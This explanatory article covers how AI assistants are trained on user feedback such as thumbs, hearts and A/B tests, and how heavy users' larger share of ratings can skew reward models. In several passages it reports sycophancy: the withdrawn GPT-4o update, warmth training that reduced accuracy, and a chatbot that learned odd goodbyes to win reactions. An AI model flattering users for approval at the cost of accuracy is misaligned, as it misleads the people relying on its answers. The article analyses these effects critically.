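# Training AI on User Feedback, and the Weight It Gives to Heavy Users

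## What user feedback is and how it enters training

In AI assistant development, user feedback is any signal from people using a released product. The familiar examples are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. Companies also treat ordinary behavior as a rating. A user who rephrases a question was probably unhappy with the first answer, and one who returns the next day probably was not. Developers use these signals to train the next version of a model and to choose which version to release. They have plenty of this data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on their users' chats by default.

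Training on users' signals grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that depends on paid judges. A newly built language model can continue text but is poor at answering requests, and RLHF is one of the techniques that turn it into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train the language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model.

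To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected through a screening test, and had them rank the model's outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that this fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers.

An annotator of this kind follows written instructions, judges whatever is in the batch, and usually compares several responses to the same prompt. A user has no instructions, rates only when they feel like it, and usually sees one response. The user is also nearly always judging an answer to their own prompt. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses as an open question, and traces it to the researcher John Schulman. The worry is sycophancy, telling people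 what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### From a click to a changed model

When a user clicks the thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but unless each user's ratings keep some anonymous tag, nobody working with the data afterwards can tell whether a thousand ratings came from a thousand people or from ten.

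Engineers then turn the conversation into a labeled example. It has a context *x* (everything up to and including the request), a response *y* (the draft) and a label *s*, which is 1 because the user approved. Finding examples to label 0 is harder. A thumbs-down is an obvious candidate, but many answers draw no click at all, and silence is ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats an observed signal as the joint outcome of two things, which amounts to a product:

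$$Y = Y^{*} \times T$$

Here *Y\** is 1 if the user liked the response, *T* is 1 if the user gives feedback, and *Y* is what the company observes. A zero can therefore mean that the user disliked the response, or that they liked it but gave no feedback. Some developers train on these ambiguous zeros anyway. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on heart reactions and gave a 0 to every response without a heart.

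The labeled examples go into a reward model. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, use a standard loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = -\left[\,s \log p(x,y) + (1-s)\log\bigl(1-p(x,y)\bigr)\right]$$

where *p(x, y)* is the predicted probability that the user gives the signal. If the reward model had put that probability at 0.9 for the landlord letter, the click costs it a loss of about 0.11; at 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and training pushes the prediction up. Annotators' comparisons call for a different loss:

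$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_{c}) - r(x,y_{r})\bigr)$$

with *y<sub>c</sub>* the chosen response, *y<sub>r</sub>* the rejected one, *r* the reward model's score and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts, so a generous judge and a strict one who prefer the same response supply the same label. A lone thumbs-up has no such protection. It mixes the quality of the answer with the readiness of that particular person to click.

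Reinforcement learning comes next. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores the responses it writes, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behavior.

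The reward model can score responses that no user has seen, which is how one person's rating affects the answers other people get. If responses that open by complimenting the user tended to get thumbs-ups, training makes such openings more common, both when users ask for help with a letter to a landlord and perhaps when they ask about medication. Everyone then gets the changed model, including people who have never rated anything.

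The length of the loop varies widely. Meta deployed eight versions of its social chat model between August 2024 and April 2025. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ships a new version of its model as often as every five hours.

### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is a rating the user chooses to give. An implicit signal is behavior that the company reads as a rating.

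| Signal | Kind | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | One response marked good or bad |
| Emoji reaction, such as a heart | Explicit | A reaction to one response |
| Written comment | Explicit | What the user liked or disliked |
| Side-by-side choice | Explicit | Which of two responses the user preferred |
| Text of the next message | Implicit | Praise, complaint, correction or a rephrased request |
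| Regenerated answer | Implicit | A request for another attempt |
| Copying or sharing | Implicit | That the user took the response elsewhere |
| Length of chat | Implicit | Whether another message follows, and how many |
| Return visit | Implicit | Whether the user is active again after a day or a week |

Researchers use the terms "implicit" and "explicit" loosely. Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, although the user has to press and hold a message to leave one. Some features produce both kinds of signal. In the ChatGPT interface of May 2023, a user could regenerate an answer (implicit) and then mark the new one as better, worse or the same (explicit). *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) analysed this interface, drawing on a survey of 526 users, and found that it encouraged quick, frequent, individual feedback about performance and discouraged discussion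 among users. So even explicit feedback depends partly on which buttons the company provides.

Implicit signals need more interpretation, and the same event can be a good or a bad sign. Nie and colleagues counted another message from the user within ten minutes as a good sign. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined follow-up messages in two public collections of chatbot logs and sorted the negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for missing information. Later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Users may well enjoy a long chat with an AI character on Instagram, but a chat about a spreadsheet formula may be long because the user keeps complaining about the answers.

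Some behavior is better evidence than this. Cursor measures whether the code its model wrote is still in the user's project later, which depends less on how the answer first looked.

### Reward, filter and release test

In the case of the landlord letter, user feedback entered training by the most direct route, in which ratings are used as a reward. OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

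Ratings can instead filter the examples a model trains on. Nie and colleagues did this by rejection sampling. For each prompt from user traffic, a model writes several responses, a reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score exceeds a threshold. The chat model then learns to imitate the selected responses. The team built predictors for five user signals but kept only two, thumbs-up and continuing the chat. They used these two for rejection sampling and not for reinforcement learning, and they regard how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning as an open question.

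In a milder version, feedback only points developers to failures, and users don't have to decide what a better answer would be. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, added more labeled comparisons, and trained reward models for GPT-4 on the combined data.

The remaining route is the release test. When a candidate model is finished, the company runs an A/B test: it randomly assigns some users to the candidate and others to the current model, and compares how the two groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Meta typically gave each group 10 percent of traffic and read the results over a week, as a percentage lift:

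$$\text{Lift} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{average in the test group}}{\text{average in the control group}} - 1\right)$$

Release tests shape a model even when no user ratings enter training. Suppose a team trains five candidate models entirely on paid annotators' judgments, and their responses differ slightly in length or warmth. The team releases the model users like best and builds the next five from it. After enough rounds, the product has drifted toward whatever users approve of. This influence is slower than that of a reward, because each test only chooses among a few finished models. It is also easier to overlook, because a full list of the training data would not reveal it. A user who opts out of training may still influence which model is released, because a test needs only counts of clicks and visits.

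Companies can test training methods the same way they test models. Meta switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it increased engagement, or use of the product, in an A/B test. A release test does not always need live users. Han and colleagues propose first scoring each candidate model with their reward model and holding back any that would lower the predicted rate of hearts.

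### Why developers want it

The obvious attraction of user feedback is its volume. The InstructGPT reward model used 33,000 prompts, and Lambert treats a six-week annotation contract worth about $500,000 as a small one. King and colleagues cite a figure of 700 million ChatGPT users in August 2025. If one in a thousand rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would have 700,000 ratings a week at almost no cost.

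User feedback is also recent, which matters for training. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' judgments up to late September 2024 and tested it on judgments that annotators made during live chats over the next three months. It picked the preferred response 50 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. They suggest that the conversations had shifted, or that live chat is harder to predict. Either way, developers have to keep collecting data, and a product in daily use supplies it continuously.

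Han and colleagues argue most strongly about whose priorities count. Annotators apply guidelines that researchers wrote, while users have purposes and circumstances that neither group may have thought of. This argument seems right, if incomplete, and Ouyang and colleagues' concession about whose preferences InstructGPT reflected supports it. Jackson and colleagues make a related point about coding. A developer can simulate the user's computer fairly well, but simulating the user is much harder, and training on real interactions makes that unnecessary.

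Annotators are still needed. Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward because the researchers could control the quality of that data, while the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

More data can help with noise, but it is harder to establish what the signal measures once the noise has averaged out. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it leads by definition to a better model, but this conclusion depends heavily on that condition.

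Heavy users, people who use a product far more than the typical user does, can dominate the feedback data even if they rate no larger a fraction of their messages than anyone else. Someone who sends 200 messages a day and rates one in fifty supplies forty times as many ratings as someone who sends five and rates the same fraction. The first person's signal share, the fraction of all feedback that comes from them, is therefore forty times as large, and an average over ratings gives their taste forty times the weight. In 2022, OpenAI guarded against a similar imbalance by keeping no more than 200 prompts from any one user ID for InstructGPT, although those users supplied only the prompts and contractors judged the responses.

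The other difficulty is that approval in the moment may be the wrong thing to count. The person with the landlord letter clicked as soon as they had read the draft. They might have rated it differently after seeing the landlord's reply or showing the letter to a lawyer. Their click recorded momentary approval, which is a user's reaction when a response appears. Considered judgment is what the same user would say after time, relevant information and reflection. Giving every user an equal vote would not make the votes more considered, and asking only the heaviest users to reflect for a week would still leave everyone else out.

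## Which users supply the feedback

A person's signal share depends on how many responses they see and how often they rate one. For person *i*, let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the number of responses they see and *f<sub>i</sub>* the chance that they rate any one of them. Their signal share is then

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{n_i f_i}{\sum_j n_j f_j}$$

The denominator adds up everyone's expected ratings, including those of person *i*. A group's share is the sum of its members' shares.

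Take an invented example, a chatbot with 100 users. Ninety of them are light users and ten are heavy users.

| Invented example | 90 light users | 10 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Responses each person sees in a week | 5 | 200 |
| Chance of rating a response | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected ratings a week from the whole group | 2.25 | 20 |
| Share of all ratings | 10% | 90% |

Heavy users, who make up a tenth of all users, supply about 90 percent of the ratings. A heavy user rates twice a week and a light user once every forty weeks, so one heavy user counts as much as eighty light ones.

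Most of this comes from *n*. If heavy users rated only 0.5 percent of responses, like everyone else, they would still supply 82 percent of the ratings. At half that rate, they would supply 69 percent. For each heavy user to have the same weight as a light user, heavy users would have to rate only about one response in 8,000.

Implicit signals depend even more on *n*. A company can record, for almost any response, whether the user sent another message, so *f* is close to 1 for everyone and each person's share of the signals is roughly their share of use. Return visits are an exception, because a company that counts active days gets at most seven a week from each user.

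### How unevenly people use chatbots

ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is an average of about 26 messages per user. The average would be about the same if everyone sent 26 messages or if a tenth of users sent 200 each and the rest sent six or seven.

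OpenAI must know which is closer to the truth, but its public statistics don't show it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a collection of usage statistics updated in October, breaks messages down by topic, age group, subscription plan and region. It contains no ratings and no distribution of messages per user. OpenAI says the Signals program aims to give an aggregated view of use, not to track individuals. That is reasonable for privacy, but it means outsiders can't calculate any user's signal share, or even that of the top tenth of users.

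An OpenAI chart discussed in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge shows that ChatGPT users above the 95th percentile of usage used seven times as many "thinking capabilities" as the median paid user. This covers only one kind of feature, so it is weak evidence about messages overall.

The aggregated figures do show some differences between groups. People under 35 still sent the largest share of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in the first quarter of 2026, though older users' share was growing, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that, in a sample of accounts opened from October 2025 onward, users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Established users therefore tend to have a larger *n* than newcomers.

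Complete histories from individual users are more informative. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who exported 202,590 conversations going back as far as December 2022. Users had a mean of 161.8 conversations and a median of 60. A quarter had 15 or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more.

Even if every user in the lower three quarters had the most conversations possible for their quarter (15, 60 and 193, respectively), the top quarter would still account for about 59 percent of all conversations. The bottom half could account for at most 12 percent.

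Part of this gap exists because people who joined in 2022 had three years to accumulate conversations, much longer than the last to join. The participants were also unusual, since the researchers recruited them through a platform for paid online micro-work and they were willing to share their chat histories for money.

The public WildChat collection is far more lopsided. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. The first release, *WildChat* (2024), has 1,009,245 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five per address. A later version has nearly 4.7 million conversations from over 2.6 million users. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95 percent of those users had just one conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random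 sample of 300 of the 837 had about 125,000 conversations in total. If the rest were as active, the 837 made up 0.03 percent of users and produced roughly 7 percent of the conversations.

An IP address does not reliably identify one person, however. A university may put thousands of students behind one address, and one student may use several. To clean the data, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about one in seven. Some of those addresses were presumably shared networks, but the conversation limit also excludes genuine heavy users, such as one person with 162 conversations. Some of the later traffic also looks like software sending the same prompt template repeatedly.

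WildChat probably attracted heavy users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) points out that it was free, required no account and did not have the usual limits on how much a person could send. The donated histories are probably a better guide to an ordinary product, because each one comes from a known person with an ordinary account.

Both sources count conversations, while *n* counts responses. The difference can be large. *Bowling with ChatGPT* compares the 300 WildChat users with its own collection of ChatGPT histories, from people who met the same activity threshold. The WildChat users had 125,000 conversations and 327,000 turns, while the second group had 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns. A company that judged the groups by their conversation counts would think them nearly equal, although the second had over twice as many chances to give feedback.

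### How often people rate

Much less is known about *f*. In their 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that 76 percent had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, and 29 percent had written a comment. Just over half of those who had given a thumbs rating said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

These figures are almost certainly too high for users in general. The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and a ChatGPT Discord server, and they screened other candidates with questions about chatbot use and feedback. Over 40 percent of respondents had seriously used AI, machine learning or data science tools before ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT users, or even those who give feedback.

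Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, but the association was weak (Cramér's V = 0.166, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). More frequent users also seemed more likely to write comments, but that result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

Even the weak association does not establish that frequent users have a higher *f*, because a daily user has had more chances to click. Suppose two people each rate 0.5 percent of the responses they see. If one has seen 50 responses, the chance that they have rated any is about 22 percent. If the other has seen 2,000, they have almost certainly rated at least one. A survey of who has ever given a rating would show a difference between these two people, although they rate the same fraction of responses. Experienced users may also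 rate a smaller fraction once the novelty has worn off. The survey cannot settle this, because it relied on people's memories and the researchers had no access to ChatGPT's feedback records.

Some rating platforms publish their records, which show the product of *n* and *f*. The one most like a chatbot is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), so the average user had voted fewer than three times. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models whose versions stayed fixed. The most active 1 percent of voter identifiers cast 22 percent of the votes, an average of about 70 each, compared with about 2.5 for each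 of the rest. The identifiers come from network addresses, so the same caution applies as with WildChat.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, shows a similar pattern, and its users' identities are more reliable. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analyzed 212.9 million ratings from about 1.07 million raters. The top 1 percent of raters gave 23.1 percent of the ratings, and the top 10 percent gave 61.5 percent. Raters in the top 1 percent averaged about 4,600 ratings each, and those in the bottom 90 percent averaged about 85. The true concentration is probably higher, because the researchers excluded raters with fewer than ten ratings.

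Ratings are sometimes spread more evenly across users. On 3D Arena, where people vote on computer-generated 3D objects, the median user cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2. *3D Arena* (2025) presents this as broad participation rather than the work of a few "super voters." That seems fair, although the 3.7 percent of users who cast more than 50 votes must have supplied at least 12 percent of the total.

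The top tenth of Community Notes raters supply 61.5 percent of the ratings, which is well below the 90 percent in the invented example but still about six times an equal share. The share may be different for a chatbot, because people join Community Notes or visit an arena to judge things, whereas they open ChatGPT to get something done, and many ignore the rating buttons. If a few users click habitually and nearly everyone else never does, chatbot ratings could be more concentrated than those on Community Notes. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

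### People who supply no feedback

Some people affected by a chatbot's output have a signal share of zero. The landlord in the earlier example may care a great deal about how a chatbot writes to landlords, but has no way to rate the letter. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that a person has to prompt ChatGPT before they can rate it, so the feedback system excludes non-users by design. Some users have never used the feedback features either. Among the 78 respondents who gave a reason for this, the most common was that they had not known about the features.

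Missing feedback from people who leave the product is a harder problem, because their departure can make the ratings look better. If, for example, 100 users each rate one response a week, and fifty of them like 80 percent of the responses they rate while the other fifty like 40 percent, the approval rate is 60 percent. If half of the less satisfied group then leaves, approval rises to 67 percent although the model has not changed. The company might read this as progress, and the next model would train on fewer complaints from the people the current one served badly. People who try a chatbot only once rarely leave a rating, and they made up nearly all the users in the later WildChat data.

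OpenAI's opt-out from training does not cover conversations in which the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Opting out therefore withdraws the implicit signals in a user's chats but leaves the explicit ones, which record the moments when the user felt strongly enough to click. A user who wants to withhold everything has to change the setting and also avoid the buttons.

Business customers may also be missing from the feedback. OpenAI leaves enterprise accounts out of the Signals data and notes that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses. This exclusion applies to published statistics and does not show whether OpenAI trains on those accounts. If a contract does keep a firm's conversations out of training, an employee who uses the assistant all day at work supplies no feedback there, though their occasional questions at home might still count. A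 heavy user can therefore supply only a small share of the feedback.

### Whether heavy users want different things

If heavy users wanted the same responses as everyone else, it would hardly matter that they supplied most of the ratings. A company could collect 90 percent of its feedback from a tenth of its users and still train about the same reward model as it would with feedback spread evenly across all of them.

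WildChat provides a clear example of heavy users asking for different things from other users. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to classify 573,453 English-language conversations, and checked its judgments against their own on a sample of 300. About 34 percent of the conversations contained a request for fiction, defined broadly to include role-play and erotica. But 2 percent of the users who requested fiction were responsible for more than 80 percent of those conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1 percent. The total therefore greatly overstates how common requests for fiction were among users.

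Some of these users asked for versions of the same story for months. One wrote more than 30 similar prompts about a news editor called Meredith Lexington who travels back to the 1990s. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many such readers enjoy familiar plots and endless variation, while researchers who evaluate machine-written stories often mark them down as predictable. If that is right, a heavy fiction user might give a story a thumbs-up for a quality that other people consider a fault.

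The data cannot confirm this, because they show what people asked for and not how they would have rated the results. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the repetition may come from dissatisfaction. A user who asks for a tenth version of a story may have loved the first nine, or may have found none of them right.

Emotional use may be concentrated too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite research at OpenAI and MIT by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), who combined an analysis of ChatGPT use across the platform with a randomized trial. They found that emotional use was concentrated in a small subset of users and had measurable effects on well-being. That subset is not the same as heavy users in general. Someone who sends 200 programming questions a day may have no emotional attachment to the product, while someone who confides in a chatbot once a week is a light user.

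If heavy users turned out to be lonelier than other people, it might be because loneliness leads people to use a chatbot more, or because long hours with a chatbot leave less time for friends. Losing a job could also cause both heavy use and loneliness. A randomized trial can show the effects only of what the researchers assign. If they assign people to different versions of a chatbot but let everyone decide how long to talk, the trial can show how the versions differ in their effects, but any link between hours of use and loneliness is still only a correlation.

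The donated histories raise the same difficulty. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella separated conversations in which people asked for information or delegated a task from those in which they expressed themselves. Over three years, the share of expressive conversations grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. It also grew within individual users, so more expressive newcomers cannot fully explain the rise. Long use may have changed what people wanted from ChatGPT, or people may have responded to better models, since ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family over the same period.

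If heavy users prefer warmer answers, those answers get more weight in the ratings whether the preference came before the heavy use or after it. But the cause of the preference matters for predicting what happens next. If use shifts people's tastes, a product that encourages more use will gradually change the preferences that its next model learns from. If people who already had those tastes were drawn to the product, the company is giving too much weight to an existing minority.

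Heavy raters may also differ in how strict they are. Instead of choosing a winner, Chatbot Arena voters can declare both answers bad, and they did so about 17 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues found that people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to do this than those with fewer earlier votes in the same month. This may be because people become stricter with practice or because stricter people keep voting.

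Chen and colleagues could partly separate the two by following the same voter identifiers over time. Votes from these identifiers became harsher toward unchanged models by 1.90 points a month. With the number of earlier votes held constant, the rise was still 1.50 points, so most of it was associated with the passage of time rather than practice on the site. Chen and colleagues think that people's standards rose as AI improved everywhere. The most active voters were not driving the overall trend, which fell only from 1.71 to 1.65 points a month when the top 1 percent were excluded.

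Becoming stricter did not noticeably change which answers people preferred. During 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. A strict heavy user could therefore give many more thumbs-downs than a lenient light user while agreeing about which of two answers was better.

Some apparent differences between heavy and light raters come from how researchers measure them. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated each Community Notes rater's political position from their ratings. Across all raters, the positions formed a single cluster around the middle, but raters with at least 50 ratings split into two camps. This doesn't show that heavy raters are more partisan. The statistical model pulls anyone with few ratings toward the middle because there is little evidence about them, so light raters would look moderate even if they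 were just as partisan as the rest. Andreou and Sirivianos worry that a small core of active raters may not represent the wider community, but they present this only as a possibility.

A company that runs a chatbot could test this more directly by showing the same responses to randomly chosen heavy and light users, asking all of them for a rating, and comparing the ratings.

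## How uneven feedback becomes one reward

Even if that comparison showed that the company's heavy and light users disagreed, its reward model would still give each response a single score. With the usual training loss, that score is an average of people's approval, weighted by each person's signal share.

### How the loss produces an average

Take one response to one prompt, and suppose many users have given it a thumbs-up (labeled 1) or a thumbs-down (labeled 0). Let *a* be the fraction of labels that are 1, and *p* the probability of a thumbs-up that the reward model predicts. The average loss has the same form as the loss for a single rating (known as cross-entropy), with *a* in place of the label *s*. Its slope is

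$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-a}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when *p* is below *a* and positive when *p* is above it, so the loss is smallest at *p = a*. With enough data, the model's best prediction is simply the fraction of ratings that were positive. If person *i* approves of the response with probability *a<sub>i</sub>*, that fraction is

$$a = \sum_i \text{share}_i \, a_i$$

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for groups of people who compare pairs of responses. The loss is smallest when the reward model's predicted preference equals the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the feedback each group provides. They also prove that there is a minimum difference between the pooled model and the one that would suit a given group. This minimum is larger for groups that have more distinctive preferences or provide less of the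 feedback.

### A reversal

The invented chatbot from earlier has 90 light users and ten heavy users, and the heavy users supply 90 percent of the ratings. Suppose it can answer a common question warmly or plainly, and the two groups disagree about which is better.

| Invented example | Warm answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among heavy users | 80% | 50% |
| Approval among light users | 40% | 70% |
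| Average counted by person (10% heavy) | 44% | 68% |
| Average counted by rating (90% heavy) | 76% | 52% |

Counting by rating gives the warm answer 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. The reward model learns the numbers in the bottom row, so training favors the warm answer, although the plain one is far more popular when each person counts once. This happens even though everyone in the example rated honestly. Collecting more ratings from the same users would only make the estimates of 76 and 52 more precise.

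The two answers would tie if each heavy user rated nine times as often as each light user, because heavy users would then supply half the ratings. In the invented chatbot, they rate eighty times as often.

Reinforcement learning then turns a moderate gap in the scores into a large difference in behavior. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point. With that penalty, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, the ideal result of training is

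$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π<sub>base</sub> is the chance that the original model writes response *y* to prompt *x*, π is the chance after training, *r* is the reward and β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose the original model wrote warm and plain answers equally often, and β is 10. The gap of 0.24 between the rewards makes the warm answer about eleven times as likely as the plain one, so the trained model gives it 92 percent of the time.

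The company would think this had gone well, because approval among the ratings it receives would rise from 64 to 74 percent. Average approval with each user counted equally would fall from 56 to 46 percent, but the company would see this only if it calculated each user's approval separately.

Chakraborty and colleagues observed a similar effect in an experiment. They used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different preferences, trained one reward model on the mixture, and tested how often it picked the response that each group preferred. When the groups were the same size, it picked one group's preferred response 70 percent of the time. This fell to 49 percent, about the same as guessing, when the other group was twice as large, and to 42 percent when it was ten times as large. The experiment varied the number of users, not how often each one rated, but the loss treats ten ratings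 from one person exactly like one rating from each of ten people. Real heavy and light users probably disagree less neatly than the simulated groups did.

A minority can lose out even when nobody opposes what it wants. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80 percent of the simulated feedback was based on a preference for positive text and 20 percent on a preference for short text. The majority hardly cared about length, so a short, positive review would have suited everyone. But the trained model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

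### When the conversation reveals the user

The reversal depends on the reward model being unable to distinguish heavy users from light ones. A reward model scores a response together with its context, which may contain clues about the user. Han and colleagues, for instance, gave theirs up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. If heavy users' conversations are recognizably different, the model can learn to predict 80 percent approval for a warm answer in those conversations and 40 percent in the others. Training would then produce warm answers for heavy users and plain ones for light users. Heavy users would still supply 90 percent of the ratings, but their share would no longer determine which answers light users get.

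A weak clue does not achieve this. Suppose a formal greeting is three times as common in light users' rated conversations as in heavy users'. Among conversations that begin with one, heavy users' share of the ratings falls from 90 to 75 percent, and the warm answer still wins by 70 to 55. The result would reverse only if the greeting were more than nine times as common among light users.

Language models respond to clues about who is talking, but not consistently. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, and asked for film recommendations. Depending on the model, the hints significantly changed the recommendations in four to seven of nine conditions. Hints that the user was Black or a child affected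 all five models, while hints that the user was white affected none. Han and colleagues built their reward model from one of the five, Llama 3 8B. It could presumably pick up some differences between heavy and light users, but not necessarily the ones that matter.

Models also tend to treat a user as typical. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether leading models could infer people's preferences from their past conversations. The models were right 49 percent of the time when a preference fitted a common stereotype, but only 33 percent of the time when it contradicted one. Newer models may do better. But if a reward model has the same tendency, the person it treats as typical will be whoever supplied most of the ratings in its training data, which in the invented example is a heavy user.

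Telling the model who the user is may not be enough either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models poorly matched the opinions of several demographic groups, and that prompting them to take a particular group's view did not fix this.

### What still reaches everyone

Many conversations give almost no clue about whether someone is a heavy user. A new user who types a one-line question could become one or never come back. In these cases, the model's answer will follow whatever the pooled ratings favored for similar questions. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot hard on heart reactions, it began to say goodbye for no reason, most often when the user's message was unclear or contained no clear instruction.

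Even when the context is clear, the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produce the answers for everyone, so training on one kind of conversation can change others. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers had a model rewrite replies in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve every factual detail, and then trained models on the results. The trained models became less accurate and more sycophantic. If heavy users' ratings push a chatbot toward warmth in role-play, someone asking about medication might get less reliable answers.

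A reward model must also fit all its comparisons with one shared set of parameters, so it may misrank a pair of responses that everyone agrees on in order to fit other comparisons that affect the loss more. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank one response below another even when every annotator preferred the first. The proof doesn't show that this happens often, but it suggests that a small group can't count on its ratings having an effect, even where nobody disagrees with them.

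Companies also choose a chatbot's default personality, which is the tone it uses unless the user asks for a different one. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it conceded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "a single default can't capture every preference". Users can sometimes change the default, but someone who opens ChatGPT twice a month is less likely to look for the setting than someone who uses it all day. Infrequent users, who have the least influence over the default, are therefore probably the most likely to be stuck with it.

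### Hidden context and Borda count

Asking users to compare two responses removes differences in how strictly they rate, but not in how much feedback each person contributes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when a reward model learns from comparisons influenced by hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the model. Whether a comparison came from a heavy or a light user is hidden context unless it can be inferred from the conversation.

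They prove that a reward model trained on such pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The scores come from counting how many people prefer each color in each pairing.

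| Color | Wins against the other two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 against green, 2 against blue | 7 |
| Blue | 3 against red, 3 against green | 6 |
| Green | 0 against red, 2 against blue | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. This isn't obviously a bad result, because two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the rule rewards options that are broadly acceptable, and its critics complain that this favors bland ones.

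With user feedback, though, any compromise is between ratings rather than people. If the two people who like red best each supplied half as many comparisons as the others, red's score would fall to 5 and blue would win with 6, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

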